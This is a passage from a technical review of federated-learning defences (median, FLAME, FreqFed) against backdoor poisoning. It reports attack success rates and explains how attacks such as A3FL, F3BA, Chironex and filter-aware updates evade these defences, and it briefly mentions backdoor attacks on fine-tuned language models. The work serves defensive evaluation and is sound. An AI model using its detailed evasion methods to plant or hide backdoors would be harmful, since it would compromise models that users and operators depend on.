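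BackFed tested five triggers this way: a fixed patch of pixels, a patch split among the attackers (DBA), edge-case images, and two triggers that the attackers optimise against the global model (A3FL and IBA). In A3FL, one attacker designs a small patch and shares it with the others. In IBA, the attackers train a second network to generate the trigger.

Neither the median nor FLAME was a reliable defence against the backdoor attacks. With the fixed patch, the mean attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack was 58.2% without a defence, 59.5% with the median and 84.2% with FLAME. The median reduced the ASR of the split trigger from 37.8% to 16.2%, but FLAME raised it to 49.6%. Both optimised triggers had an ASR of more than 98% under either rule.

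The mean ASR does not show how high the ASR rose or how long the backdoor lasted, so the table gives the peak ASR and the backdoor's lifespan (the number of rounds with ASR above 50% after the attack stopped). The last column gives the share of poisoned models that FLAME's filter rejected.

| Trigger | Peak ASR, no defence | Peak ASR, median | Lifespan, no defence | Lifespan, median | Poisoned models rejected by FLAME |
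|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 70.5% | 90.9% | 263 | 6 | 11.5% |
| Split patch | 46.1% | 54.7% | 0 | 0 | 35.6% |
| Edge-case | 50.5% | 99.5% | 0 | 26 | 7.0% |
| A3FL | 98.2% | 100% | 299 | 92 | 10.3% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 299 | 299 | 11.1% |

With the median, the fixed patch worked in up to 90.9% of cases, more than with plain averaging and no defence, but the backdoor disappeared within six rounds of the attack ending. An operator who released the model at that peak would have been worse off with the median.

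Dao and colleagues explain that the attackers poisoned a limited share of their data, so the poisoned models differed only slightly from the global model. The median can discard extreme values, but the poisoned models' values weren't extreme.

FLAME's filter mostly removed honest models. Rounds with at least one attacker had about 1.5 attackers on average. With the fixed patch, the filter caught 11.5% of the poisoned models, and only 4.1% of the models it rejected were poisoned. These figures imply that it rejected about four models per round, which would have raised the attackers' share of the averaged models from about 15% to 23%.

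Rejecting four of the ten models at random would have caught 40% of the poisoned ones on average, so the filter did worse than chance. One possible reason is that FLAME's distance favours short updates, as described earlier, but BackFed's published results don't include the updates' lengths. FLAME also rejected 39.3% of the models in rounds with no attackers. This is close to its maximum of 40%, because it keeps a cluster of at least six of the ten models.

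Differences in the server learning rate, the fraction of each round's change that the server applies, may also explain part of the rise in ASR. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for defences that use one. They found that with plain averaging, a low rate makes a backdoor grow more slowly but last longer. As published, the median and FLAME have no such setting and apply the whole change. If they ran that way in BackFed while plain averaging used a rate of 0.1, their models would have picked up and lost the backdoor faster, which fits the median's figures for the fixed patch. This wouldn't explain why FLAME's filter missed so many poisoned models.

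The median did better on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting divided by writer, where the server drew 30 clients per round. It reduced the ASR of the fixed patch from 65.2% to 26.4%, but it reduced that of the edge-case attack only from 91.6% to 88.5% and had no effect on IBA. FLAME's filter rejected 69.4% of the models with the fixed patch and 79.4% of those with the split patch. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 50%. The filter caught only 7.0% of the edge-case models and 1.3% of the IBA models. BackFed doesn't give FLAME's ASR on this dataset.

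The timing of the attack also matters. BackFed tested attackers who take part in only one round and enlarge their updates, as in model replacement. The median handles enlarged updates best, and it lowered the ASR from 99.4% to 49.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.6% to 0.7% on handwriting.

Krum, which picks the model closest to its neighbours, showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR on CIFAR-10 of 75.8% in the one-round attack but only 5.1% when the attackers poisoned the model gradually. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged models lie close to one another, so Krum tends to choose one of them. Krum had an ASR of 100% on every dataset in the comparisons in the FLAME and FreqFed papers, but it did far better than the median or FLAME in BackFed's longer attacks with the fixed patch.

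### Accuracy in BackFed

BackFed measures the accuracy of models trained from scratch with each rule and without attackers. These results show how much each rule reduces accuracy when there is no attack, but not how accurate the model is during one.

Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy, FLAME 72.6%, the trimmed mean 70.8% and the median 54.1%. The median took no longer to compute than the average.

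BackFed doesn't name the dataset for these figures. They appear among the handwriting results, but the 74.8% for plain averaging is also close to the 74.0% that BackFed's CIFAR-10 model reached before the attack. Whichever dataset it was, the median lost more than 20 points without any attackers. This suggests that the median itself caused much of the loss in the designers' comparisons, although BackFed's data were more uneven than the random sets of images in the FLAME paper.

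### Errors in attack code

Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in the published code for several attacks. The most common is adding the trigger at the wrong point. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values before processing them, and most of the attacks add the trigger after this step, but a real attacker can only change the original image. Suppose the code subtracts 0.5 from each pixel's brightness and divides the result by 0.25. A trigger pixel with a value of 3 after rescaling would need an original brightness of 1.25, which is brighter than pure white, so the test would be using a trigger that no real attacker could create.

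Three other errors affected individual attacks:

- **A3FL.** The code allowed values from −2 to 2 in triggered images, whereas Dao and colleagues say that they must lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much less effective after they corrected this. (The original range would be about right for data rescaled as in the example above, so the criticism depends on how the code prepares its images.)
- **Neurotoxin.** The same poisoned data served for training and testing, so a model could score well by memorising them. The attack also tried to turn only one class into another, while most studies try to turn every class into the target.
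- **3DFed.** A mistake in calculating distances between clusters made DeepSight much worse at finding poisoned models.

The first two errors make an attack look stronger than it is, and the third makes a rival defence look weaker, though that defence is not one of the three rules compared here. Nguyen and colleagues used the original published code for constrain-and-scale, DBA and the edge-case attack, so any errors in that code would have carried over into their results. The effect on the comparison is unclear, because an unrealistic trigger may be easier to plant without necessarily making the poisoned model harder to filter out.

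BackFed may have errors of its own. Dao and colleagues name FLAME as a possible example, because its clustering is sensitive to settings such as the minimum cluster size. Their paper does not list the settings for each defence, which are in the published code.

### What a test of distributed backdoors measures

DBA's results depend heavily on which clients take part in each round. Without a defence, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 93.8% in the designers' tests and 37.8% in BackFed. Lian and colleagues point out that DBA's original image experiments included all the attackers in every round of the repeated attack, while most later studies draw clients at random. Dao and colleagues found that DBA was stronger and lasted longer when they selected the attackers together, as the original study had.

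The FLAME paper used the settings from the original attack papers, so its ASR of 3.2% for DBA is against an attack that was much stronger without a defence than BackFed's version. Yet in BackFed, FLAME had an ASR of 49.6% against the weaker attack. The difference in the number of attackers can't explain this alone, because FLAME should find a smaller group easier to exclude. BackFed also had uneven data and only ten clients per round, which make filtering harder, and its attack continued for hundreds of rounds, which gave the models that FLAME missed more time to build up a backdoor.

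Lian and colleagues ran part of their study in a setting modelled on DBA, with enlarged updates. There, one attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 points of the attack success rate (ASR) of four separate attackers. So the number of poisoned updates that reach the average is more informative than the number of malicious clients. In BackFed's main CIFAR-10 tests, a malicious share of 10% means about one poisoned model per round, or about 300 over the whole attack. A study that gives only the malicious share leaves out how often the attackers took part.

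Splitting the trigger didn't help the updates get past the filters in this study, so a good result against DBA could mean only that a rule can handle several attackers with an ordinary patch. It is not strong evidence that the rule can detect an especially well-hidden attack.

The study's survey of earlier work shows that researchers have rarely tested the three rules against newer distributed attacks. It lists the defences used in each of 19 attack studies. FLAME appears in four entries, and neither FreqFed nor the coordinate-wise median appears in any, although one entry gives only the number of defences, 15, and not their names.

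### Tests that include FreqFed

The most recent comparison of FLAME and FreqFed is in *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for clients that jointly fine-tune a large language model, that is, train an existing model further on a particular task. *FedGraph* tests both rules on language models against five backdoor attacks: BadNets, CTBA, MTBA, Sleeper and VPI.

*FedGraph* gives two scores for each rule and attack. FLAME and FreqFed both have scores in 20 cases. FreqFed's first score is higher than FLAME's in 10 of them, and its second score is higher in 11. The scores vary far more between settings than between the two rules. These results don't show the clear advantage that FreqFed had in its designers' untargeted tests.

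The other independent tests of FreqFed, all described earlier, are by Huang and Yang, Dai and colleagues, and Yue and colleagues. Only the first two measured whether backdoors survived, and both found cases in which FreqFed let them through. The most serious was a DBA attack in which four of the ten clients in every round were attackers, where the ASR rose to 92.0%. FreqFed's designers had reported 0.4% for the same attack on the same dataset.

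Nobody seems to have run all three rules under BackFed's conditions. That benchmark does not include FreqFed. Because FreqFed has not been tested against the same attacks as FLAME, its absence from the benchmark is not evidence that it performs better.

### Incomplete versions of a rule

In 2022, Xu, Wang and colleagues claimed that a distributed backdoor attack on graph neural networks, which process data such as networks of molecules, could get past FLAME. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Xu's team had implemented only FLAME's clustering and left out its clipping and noise. Xu's team corrected the claim in a later version of their paper.

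The missing steps can change the result completely, as they did in the earlier test where attackers bridged the gap between poisoned and honest models. A report that FLAME failed should state whether the server also clipped the updates and added noise, and how much. Low recall alone doesn't prove that the rule failed, because FLAME isn't designed to reject every poisoned model. BackFed avoids this misinterpretation by also reporting the ASR.

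FreqFed has no later steps to leave out, but implementations of it can also differ because its published description has the gaps discussed earlier. Two teams could follow the paper and still compare clients on different coefficients.

### Counting images that already belong to the target

The attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading. FreqFed's test against 3DFed included images that already belonged to the target class, so even a clean model had an ASR of 9.9%. The size of this error depends on how well the backdoor works.

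Let $s$ be the share of test images that belong to the target class, $q$ the share of those that the model labels correctly when they carry the trigger, and $r$ the ASR on all other images. A test that counts every image then measures

$$sq+(1-s)r=r+s(q-r).$$

The last term is the error. With ten equally common classes and $q=0.84$, it is 8.4 percentage points if the backdoor never works and 3.4 points if the backdoor works on half of the other images. The error is largest when a defence has removed the backdoor, so it makes a successful defence look imperfect. With 200 classes, the error would be less than half a point.

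Subramanian and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring ASR only on images from outside the target class, and Lian and colleagues define it the same way. BackFed probably does too, since Krum's mean ASR there was 1.8% against the split patch on CIFAR-10. That would be hard to achieve if images already in the target class, a tenth of the total, counted as successes.

This correction doesn't make different studies directly comparable. Subramanian and colleagues average the ASR over the last 100 of 200 rounds, while Dao and colleagues average it over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Subramanian and colleagues also vary the defences they test by attack, running FLAME against DBA and 3DFed but the trimmed mean against constrain-and-scale. This lets them compare their own rule with a suitable rival each time, but an average over all six attacks would not rank those rivals fairly.

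### The results side by side

The table below shows the main backdoor results for the three rules. Each cell gives ASR and then MA, both in percent. A dash means the study does not report that figure for that rule. Comparisons within a row are fairer than those between rows, because the rows differ in the share of attackers, the data and the length of the attack.

All of FreqFed's figures here come from its designers. The rows from Dao and colleagues have no MA because they measured accuracy only when there was no attack.

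| Attack and data | Tested by | No defence | Median | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | Nguyen and colleagues | 100 / 22.6 | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 22.3 | – / – |
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | Fereidooni and colleagues | 100 / 22.6 | 0 / 22.1 | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 22.6 |
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | Nguyen and colleagues | 81.9 / 89.8 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 91.9 | – / – |
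| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | Fereidooni and colleagues | 100 / 56.0 | 0 / 45.1 | 0 / 85.6 | 0 / 86.5 |
| Constrain-and-scale, device traffic | Nguyen and colleagues | 100 / 100 | 0 / 87.7 | 0 / 99.8 | – / – |
| Constrain-and-scale, device traffic | Fereidooni and colleagues | 100 / 85.4 | 100 / 89.6 | 0 / 96.1 | 0 / 96.5 |
| DBA, CIFAR-10 | Nguyen and colleagues | 93.8 / 57.4 | – / – | 3.2 / 76.2 | – / – |
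| DBA, CIFAR-10 | Fereidooni and colleagues | 93.8 / 57.4 | – / – | – / – | 0.4 / 76.2 |
| DBA, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues | 37.8 / – | 16.2 / – | 49.6 / – | – / – |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | Nguyen and colleagues | 42.8 / 84.3 | – / – | 4.0 / 79.3 | – / – |
| Edge-case with PGD, CIFAR-10 | Fereidooni and colleagues | 73.4 / 84.9 | – / – | – / – | 4.1 / 86.0 |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues | 46.6 / – | 50.7 / – | 58.0 / – | – / – |
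| PGD, CIFAR-10 | Nguyen and colleagues | 56.1 / 68.8 | – / – | 0.5 / 65.1 | – / – |
| Pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | Fereidooni and colleagues | 100 / 85.5 | – / – | – / – | 0 / 91.9 |
| Pixel trigger, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues | 58.2 / – | 59.5 / – | 84.2 / – | – / – |
| Model replacement in one round, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues | 99.4 / – | 49.8 / – | – / – | – / – |
| 3DFed, CIFAR-10 | Fereidooni and colleagues | 94.6 / 83.5 | – / – | – / – | 10.4 / 84.1 |
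| A3FL, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues | 96.9 / – | 98.9 / – | 99.6 / – | – / – |
| IBA, CIFAR-10 | Dao and colleagues | 100 / – | 100 / – | 100 / – | – / – |

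## Later attacks that imitate honest updates

Two attacks in BackFed, A3FL and IBA, had an ASR of nearly 100% under both the median and FLAME. Both attacks fit the trigger to the global model, so the malicious updates can stay close to honest ones. Other attacks change only a few weights, solve for an update that a particular filter accepts, or disguise the neurons that carry the backdoor. Several of these get past FLAME while the model stays accurate. There is less evidence on the median and almost none on FreqFed.

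### Fitting the trigger to the model

An attacker has to train a model to respond to a white patch, whereas an optimised trigger exploits responses that the model already has.

In the pixel classifier from the section on the median, 100 corner pixels are black in every ordinary image. Suppose half of their weights for "truck" are 0.016 and the other half are −0.016, left over from the random start of training. A white patch over the whole corner adds nothing to the score, because the weights cancel. To raise the score by 1, the attacker has to add 0.01 to each weight, which takes an update of length 0.1. But a trigger that whitens only the 50 pixels with positive weights already adds 0.8. Adding 0.004 to each of those 50 weights supplies the other 0.2 and takes an update of length 0.028.

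The smaller change is harder to detect with any of the measures the three rules use. This also explains why Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on a model that nobody had poisoned yet.

BackFed's attackers did not know the aggregation rule, so the failures against A3FL and IBA are strong evidence. The failures against A3FL persisted after Dao and colleagues corrected the attack's code. However, the benchmark doesn't show whether these two attacks left main-task accuracy (MA) intact.

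In PFedBA, the attackers align the backdoor's gradient with the main task's gradient. If the two gradients have equal length and are at right angles, their sum points 45° away from the main task's gradient, a cosine distance of 0.29. If they are only 20° apart, the sum is 10° away and the distance is 0.015, so the poisoned update points in almost the same direction as an honest one. PFedBA was one of the two attacks in the TASER experiment, where FreqFed had its sudden failures.

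### Changing only a few weights

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) proposes an attack called F3BA. The attackers reverse the signs of the small share of weights that matter least to the main task. They then train on poisoned data and optimise the trigger.

Flipping the signs of a few small weights barely changes the model's direction. If these weights account for a share $q$ of the model's squared length, the cosine distance between the old and new models is $2q$. Suppose the attacker flips 2% of the weights, each a tenth of the typical size. Then $q$ is about 0.0002 and the distance is about 0.0004, which a filter that compares whole models could easily miss. The median should do better, because if honest clients leave a weight unchanged, it discards any change a minority of clients makes to that weight.

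Fang and Chen tested some related defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 200 classes, but their main experiments did not include the median, FLAME or FreqFed. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0. The attackers controlled only their own clients.

The rule most similar to the median was Bulyan, which selects a set of models and then takes a kind of trimmed mean of each weight. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan held the ASR to 10.4% with two malicious clients, but the ASR was 61.2% with four. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 92.5%. Bulyan failed even though the server had set it to tolerate four attackers.

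CRFL clips the global model and adds noise, much like the last two steps of FLAME. With little noise, the ASR was close to 100%. Adding enough noise to stop the backdoor in most rounds cut the model's accuracy nearly in half.

Most of F3BA's success comes from the optimised trigger. In tests against CRFL on Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training on poisoned data had an ASR of 65.5% after 100 rounds. Reversing signs raised it to 67.5%, and optimising the trigger raised it to 99.9%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 84.5%, 85.6% and 98.8%. Reversing signs helped more after 50 rounds on Tiny-ImageNet, raising the ASR from 50.8% to 71.4%.

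### Solving for an update that the filter accepts

An attacker who knows how a filter works can look for the strongest poisoned update it will accept. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for FLAME. Its attackers start from model replacement, shorten the update to avoid clipping, and turn it towards an average of honest updates until its angle to the honest updates is no larger than the angles between them.

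Turning the poisoned update toward the honest average weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it. Suppose the filter accepts any update within 20° of the honest average. A poisoned update of length $S$ at that limit still has a component of length $S\sin 20°=0.34S$ perpendicular to the honest average, and this component can carry the backdoor. If uneven data spread the honest updates so widely that the filter accepts angles up to 45°, the component grows to $0.71S$.

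Yang and colleagues ran the attack for 200 rounds on iid pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), iid CIFAR-10 and non-iid handwriting (FEMNIST). There were apparently 50 clients, 2% to 20% of them malicious. The ASR under FLAME ranged from 43% to 96% depending on the setting, and the MA never fell more than four points below its level without an attack. DBA, which they ran for comparison, had a much lower ASR.

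They also varied what the attackers knew. Attackers who could not see the honest updates estimated them from their own clean data. Those who did not know the aggregation rule kept their updates close to the honest ones. The table averages the ASR over the three datasets and four proportions of malicious clients.

| Sees the honest updates | Knows the rule | Average ASR under FLAME |
|---|---|---|
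| Yes | Yes | 81% |
| No | Yes | 77% |
| Yes | No | 75% |
| No | No | 64% |
| DBA, for comparison | | 16% |

An earlier attack of this kind, which aims only to damage the model, failed completely against FLAME. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the geometry of the updates. To damage the model, attackers have to push against the direction that honest clients share, which a filter based on angles is good at catching. A backdoor can lie at right angles to that direction, so its attackers can follow the honest clients on the main task.

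### An attack on accuracy that separates the median from FLAME

BAPerturb, a newer untargeted attack that searches for updates near the edge of what a defence accepts, fits this explanation. Zhao, Shi and colleagues, who present it in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (2026), sort defences by whether they inspect each weight separately, as the median does, or a client's whole update, as FLAME does.

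BAPerturb does not plant a backdoor. The paper reports an "attack success rate", but this is one minus the model's accuracy, so the figures are not comparable with ASR. Converted to accuracy, they are:

| Data | Median | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61.8% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 76.2% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 82.1% |

The experiments used 1,000 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 for Fashion-MNIST, and the server drew a tenth of them in each round. The paper says only that fewer than half of the clients were malicious. It divides the data with a Dirichlet distribution but says that larger parameters make the split more uneven, the reverse of the usual convention.

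Small shifts in many weights, each within the range of honest updates, are a likely cause of the CIFAR-10 result. The median's own loss of accuracy can't explain it, because the median kept 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers sent random updates.

The order was reversed on CIFAR-10 for FedPerturb, an older attack that alters a small number of chosen weights. Accuracy was 87.1% with the median and 23.5% with FLAME. This is expected if checking each weight detects a few large changes that comparing whole updates misses. But on Fashion-MNIST, FLAME did better against the same attack, with 90.7% to the median's 68.2%, so the classification is at best a rough guide.

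### Disguising the neurons that carry the backdoor

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called Chironex. A backdoored network often relies mainly on a few neurons to recognise the trigger, and the weights around them can reveal the backdoor. In Chironex, the attacker finds these neurons and penalises their weights during training, which spreads the backdoor over other neurons. A second penalty keeps the whole model close to a clean one that the attacker has trained on its own data.

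The title refers to the frequencies of the pictures, into which the attacker blends a faint pattern so that people don't notice the trigger. These are unrelated to the frequencies of the weights that FreqFed examines, and the study did not test FreqFed.

The main tests used iid data and 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. The attackers did not need to know the aggregation rule or cooperate with each other. Under FLAME, Chironex had an ASR of 97.6% and an MA of 90.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Under the median, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was above 93%, and the MA was slightly lower than under other attacks.

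FLAME's filter accepted about 80% of the poisoned models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and nearly 60% on CIFAR-10, while rejecting around 40% of the honest ones. It therefore did about as well as rejecting models at random on CIFAR-10 and worse on the other two datasets. The results in BackFed were similar.

Under FLAME on Fashion-MNIST, removing the penalty on neurons cut the ASR from almost 100% to about 20%, and removing the penalty that keeps the model close to a clean model cut it to zero.

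Qiao and colleagues say that Chironex evades the median because its values are close to the honest ones, which makes the median more likely to select them. That is true, but such values also move the model very little. In a round with nine honest clients and one attacker, the attacker can shift the median by at most half the gap between the middle honest value and its neighbour. If clients are drawn at random, only about one round in ten would include an attacker, so the attackers would send about 20 updates over 200 rounds. It is surprising that so few small shifts produced an ASR above 93%.

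The attack's goal may have been easy to achieve. In the study, the backdoored model only has to classify class 5 as class 7, which in Fashion-MNIST's standard numbering means labeling sandals as sneakers. Making the model classify every class as the target, as most studies do, is probably harder.

Chironex also worked on uneven data. On FEMNIST, its ASR stayed above 90% until 90% of the images in each class belonged to one group of clients. When that figure reached 100%, the ASR under the median fell by about 30 points, but the MA fell by more than 50, so the median had ruined the model as well.

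### An attacker with complete information

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume a worst-case attacker that knows the rule and its settings and sees every honest update before sending its own. They argue that FLAME's steps all target updates that are conspicuous in some way, which leaves it open to small deviations by several clients. The calculation in the section on FLAME pointed to a similar weakness.

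Against FLAME, their attackers train a model that stays close to the accepted cluster in angle, uses the full length that clipping allows, and has a backdoor strong enough to survive the noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and iid data, two malicious clients achieved an ASR of 55.6%, with an MA of 82.2%. With eight, the ASR was 98.3% and the MA 80.1%. The study doesn't report accuracy without an attack, but a model protected only by a limit on update length had an accuracy of 87.9% under attack, so the FLAME model may have lost some accuracy.

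When the data was spread unevenly across clients (Dirichlet parameter 0.5), the attackers needed four clients to break FLAME instead of two. On MNIST they needed eight. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a small network on a simple task leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

They tested median-of-means, which is essentially the median with bucketing, but not the coordinate-wise median itself. Two attackers out of 20 reached an ASR of 99.8% against median-of-means by enlarging their updates. This result doesn't carry over to the plain median, because enlarging an update gains nothing against it.

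### The results together

The table gives ASR and then MA, in percent. A dash marks a missing entry.

| Attack | Data | Clients (malicious) | Attacker's knowledge | Median | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | CIFAR-10, uneven | 100 (10%) | Not the rule | 98.9 / – | 99.6 / – | Not tested |
| IBA | CIFAR-10, uneven | 100 (10%) | Not the rule | 100 / – | 100 / – | Not tested |
| PFedBA | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 200 (20%) | – | Not tested | Not tested | Sudden rises in ASR |
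| Yang and colleagues, strongest version | CIFAR-10, iid | 50 (20%) | Rule and honest updates | Not tested | 79 / 72 | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, weakest version | CIFAR-10, iid | 50 (20%) | Neither | Not tested | 63 / 72 | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, weakest version | FEMNIST, uneven | 50 (20%) | Neither | Not tested | 86 / 91 | Not tested |
| Chironex | Fashion-MNIST, iid | 1,000 (1%) | Not the rule | – | 97.6 / 90.7 | Not tested |
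| Chironex | CIFAR-10, iid | 1,000 (1%) | Not the rule | Above 93 / – | – | Not tested |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10, iid | 20 (10%) | Rule and honest updates | Not tested | 55.6 / 82.2 | Not tested |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10, iid | 20 (40%) | Rule and honest updates | Not tested | 98.3 / 80.1 | Not tested |

*SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) is missing from the table because it does not test its attack against any of the three rules. The attack adapts DBA so that the attacker needs fewer clients. It chooses the trigger's position for each picture and adjusts each malicious client's training to that client's progress. The paper claims that existing defences are ineffective but gives no results to support this. In a test with 100 clients, an operator would have noticed the attack, because the MA on MNIST fell to about 15% when the attackers struck and was still below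 80% after 80 more rounds.

### What FreqFed would see

There is little about FreqFed in these studies, but its geometry gives some idea of how it would fare. Discarding frequencies never increases the Euclidean distance between two models, so if an attacker keeps a poisoned model close to a clean one, as in Chironex, the two remain at least as close after FreqFed filters them.

In the earlier example, the honest updates were 0.5 apart after the cut (a squared distance of 0.25). Suppose the attacker's clean model is also 0.5 from each of them, and the poisoned model is 0.1 from the clean one. The poisoned model is then between 0.4 and 0.6 from every honest update. Honest clients could easily vary that much, so the filter might well accept the poisoned model.

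The cut could still expose the backdoor if the small difference lay mostly in the low frequencies and the honest models were very close together there. In its designers' tests, FreqFed stopped attackers who imitated the low frequencies of honest models, but those tests don't rule out that a more cautious attacker could succeed.

### Whether the attackers knew too much

The figures in *Hammer and Anvil* can fairly be criticised as estimates of real risk, because no real attacker sees the honest updates before sending its own. Fenaux and colleagues accept that their attacker is unrealistic, but they chose it because a defence that withstands it should also withstand weaker ones.

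Despite this objection, FLAME remains vulnerable to the other attacks. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, hiding the honest updates from attackers who knew the rule lowered the average ASR by only four points. It is fair to let attackers know the rule, since FLAME and FreqFed both assume that they do. Even attackers who knew neither the rule nor the honest updates reached an average ASR of 64%. The attackers in A3FL, IBA and Chironex did not know the rule either.

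These tests also used a realistic number of attackers by the designers' standards. Every test kept the overall share of malicious clients below half, and most kept it at 20% or less.

### Whether the tests used the whole rule

Nguyen and colleagues answered one earlier claim against FLAME by pointing out that the test had left out clipping and noise. Yang and colleagues may also have left out noise, since they describe FLAME's server as clipping, clustering and averaging but don't mention noise. Their description also has the server comparing updates, whereas FLAME's published algorithm compares whole models.

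Their clipping may also be different. The formula for the attacker's length limit subtracts the length of the global model from the clipping bound, which makes sense only if the server clips whole models rather than updates. That limit would be much looser, because a update can be large without adding much to the length of the whole model. If the global model is (10, 0), for example, an update of (0, 1) raises the length only from 10 to 10.05. Elsewhere the paper defines the bound by the lengths of the updates, so the formula may be a mistake.

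The missing noise alone probably does not explain the attack's success. With ten attackers among 50 clients, all accepted and each contributing $0.34S$ towards the backdoor, the average moves by $0.068S$ per round. Even a single attacker would move it by about $0.007S$, which is more than FLAME's noise for images, $0.001S$ along any one direction. However, this calculation treats the backdoor as a single direction in the weights, and noise may do more damage in a deep network, so a test with the complete rule is still needed.

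The objection is weaker against the other studies. Qiao et al. and Fenaux et al. describe all of FLAME's steps, although neither says how much noise the server added. Chironex's results do depend on small rounds of ten models, where FLAME needs only six similar ones to form a cluster. Nguyen et al. generally tested with far more clients per round.

### Adding a step after aggregation

Fenaux and colleagues propose fine-tuning the global model on clean data after the server has combined the clients' models. They reason that outlier filters stop large deviations and that fine-tuning can erase the small ones that get through.

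With eight of the 20 clients malicious, adding this step to FLAME lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 13.7% and the MA from 80.1% to 74.9%. On uneven data, the ASR was 12.6% and the MA was 70.1%. Some of the backdoor may have survived, because DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement had ASRs of only 3% to 4% against the same defence.

The step requires clean data on the server, which FLAME's threat model doesn't allow for. The tests used 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data, slightly fewer than one client held. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or examples from users who have agreed to share them. That may be practical for photographs but harder for private messages or medical records, which are a main reason for using federated learning.

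Fine-tuning did not rescue every rule. With median-of-means, two attackers still had an ASR of 84.7% after it.
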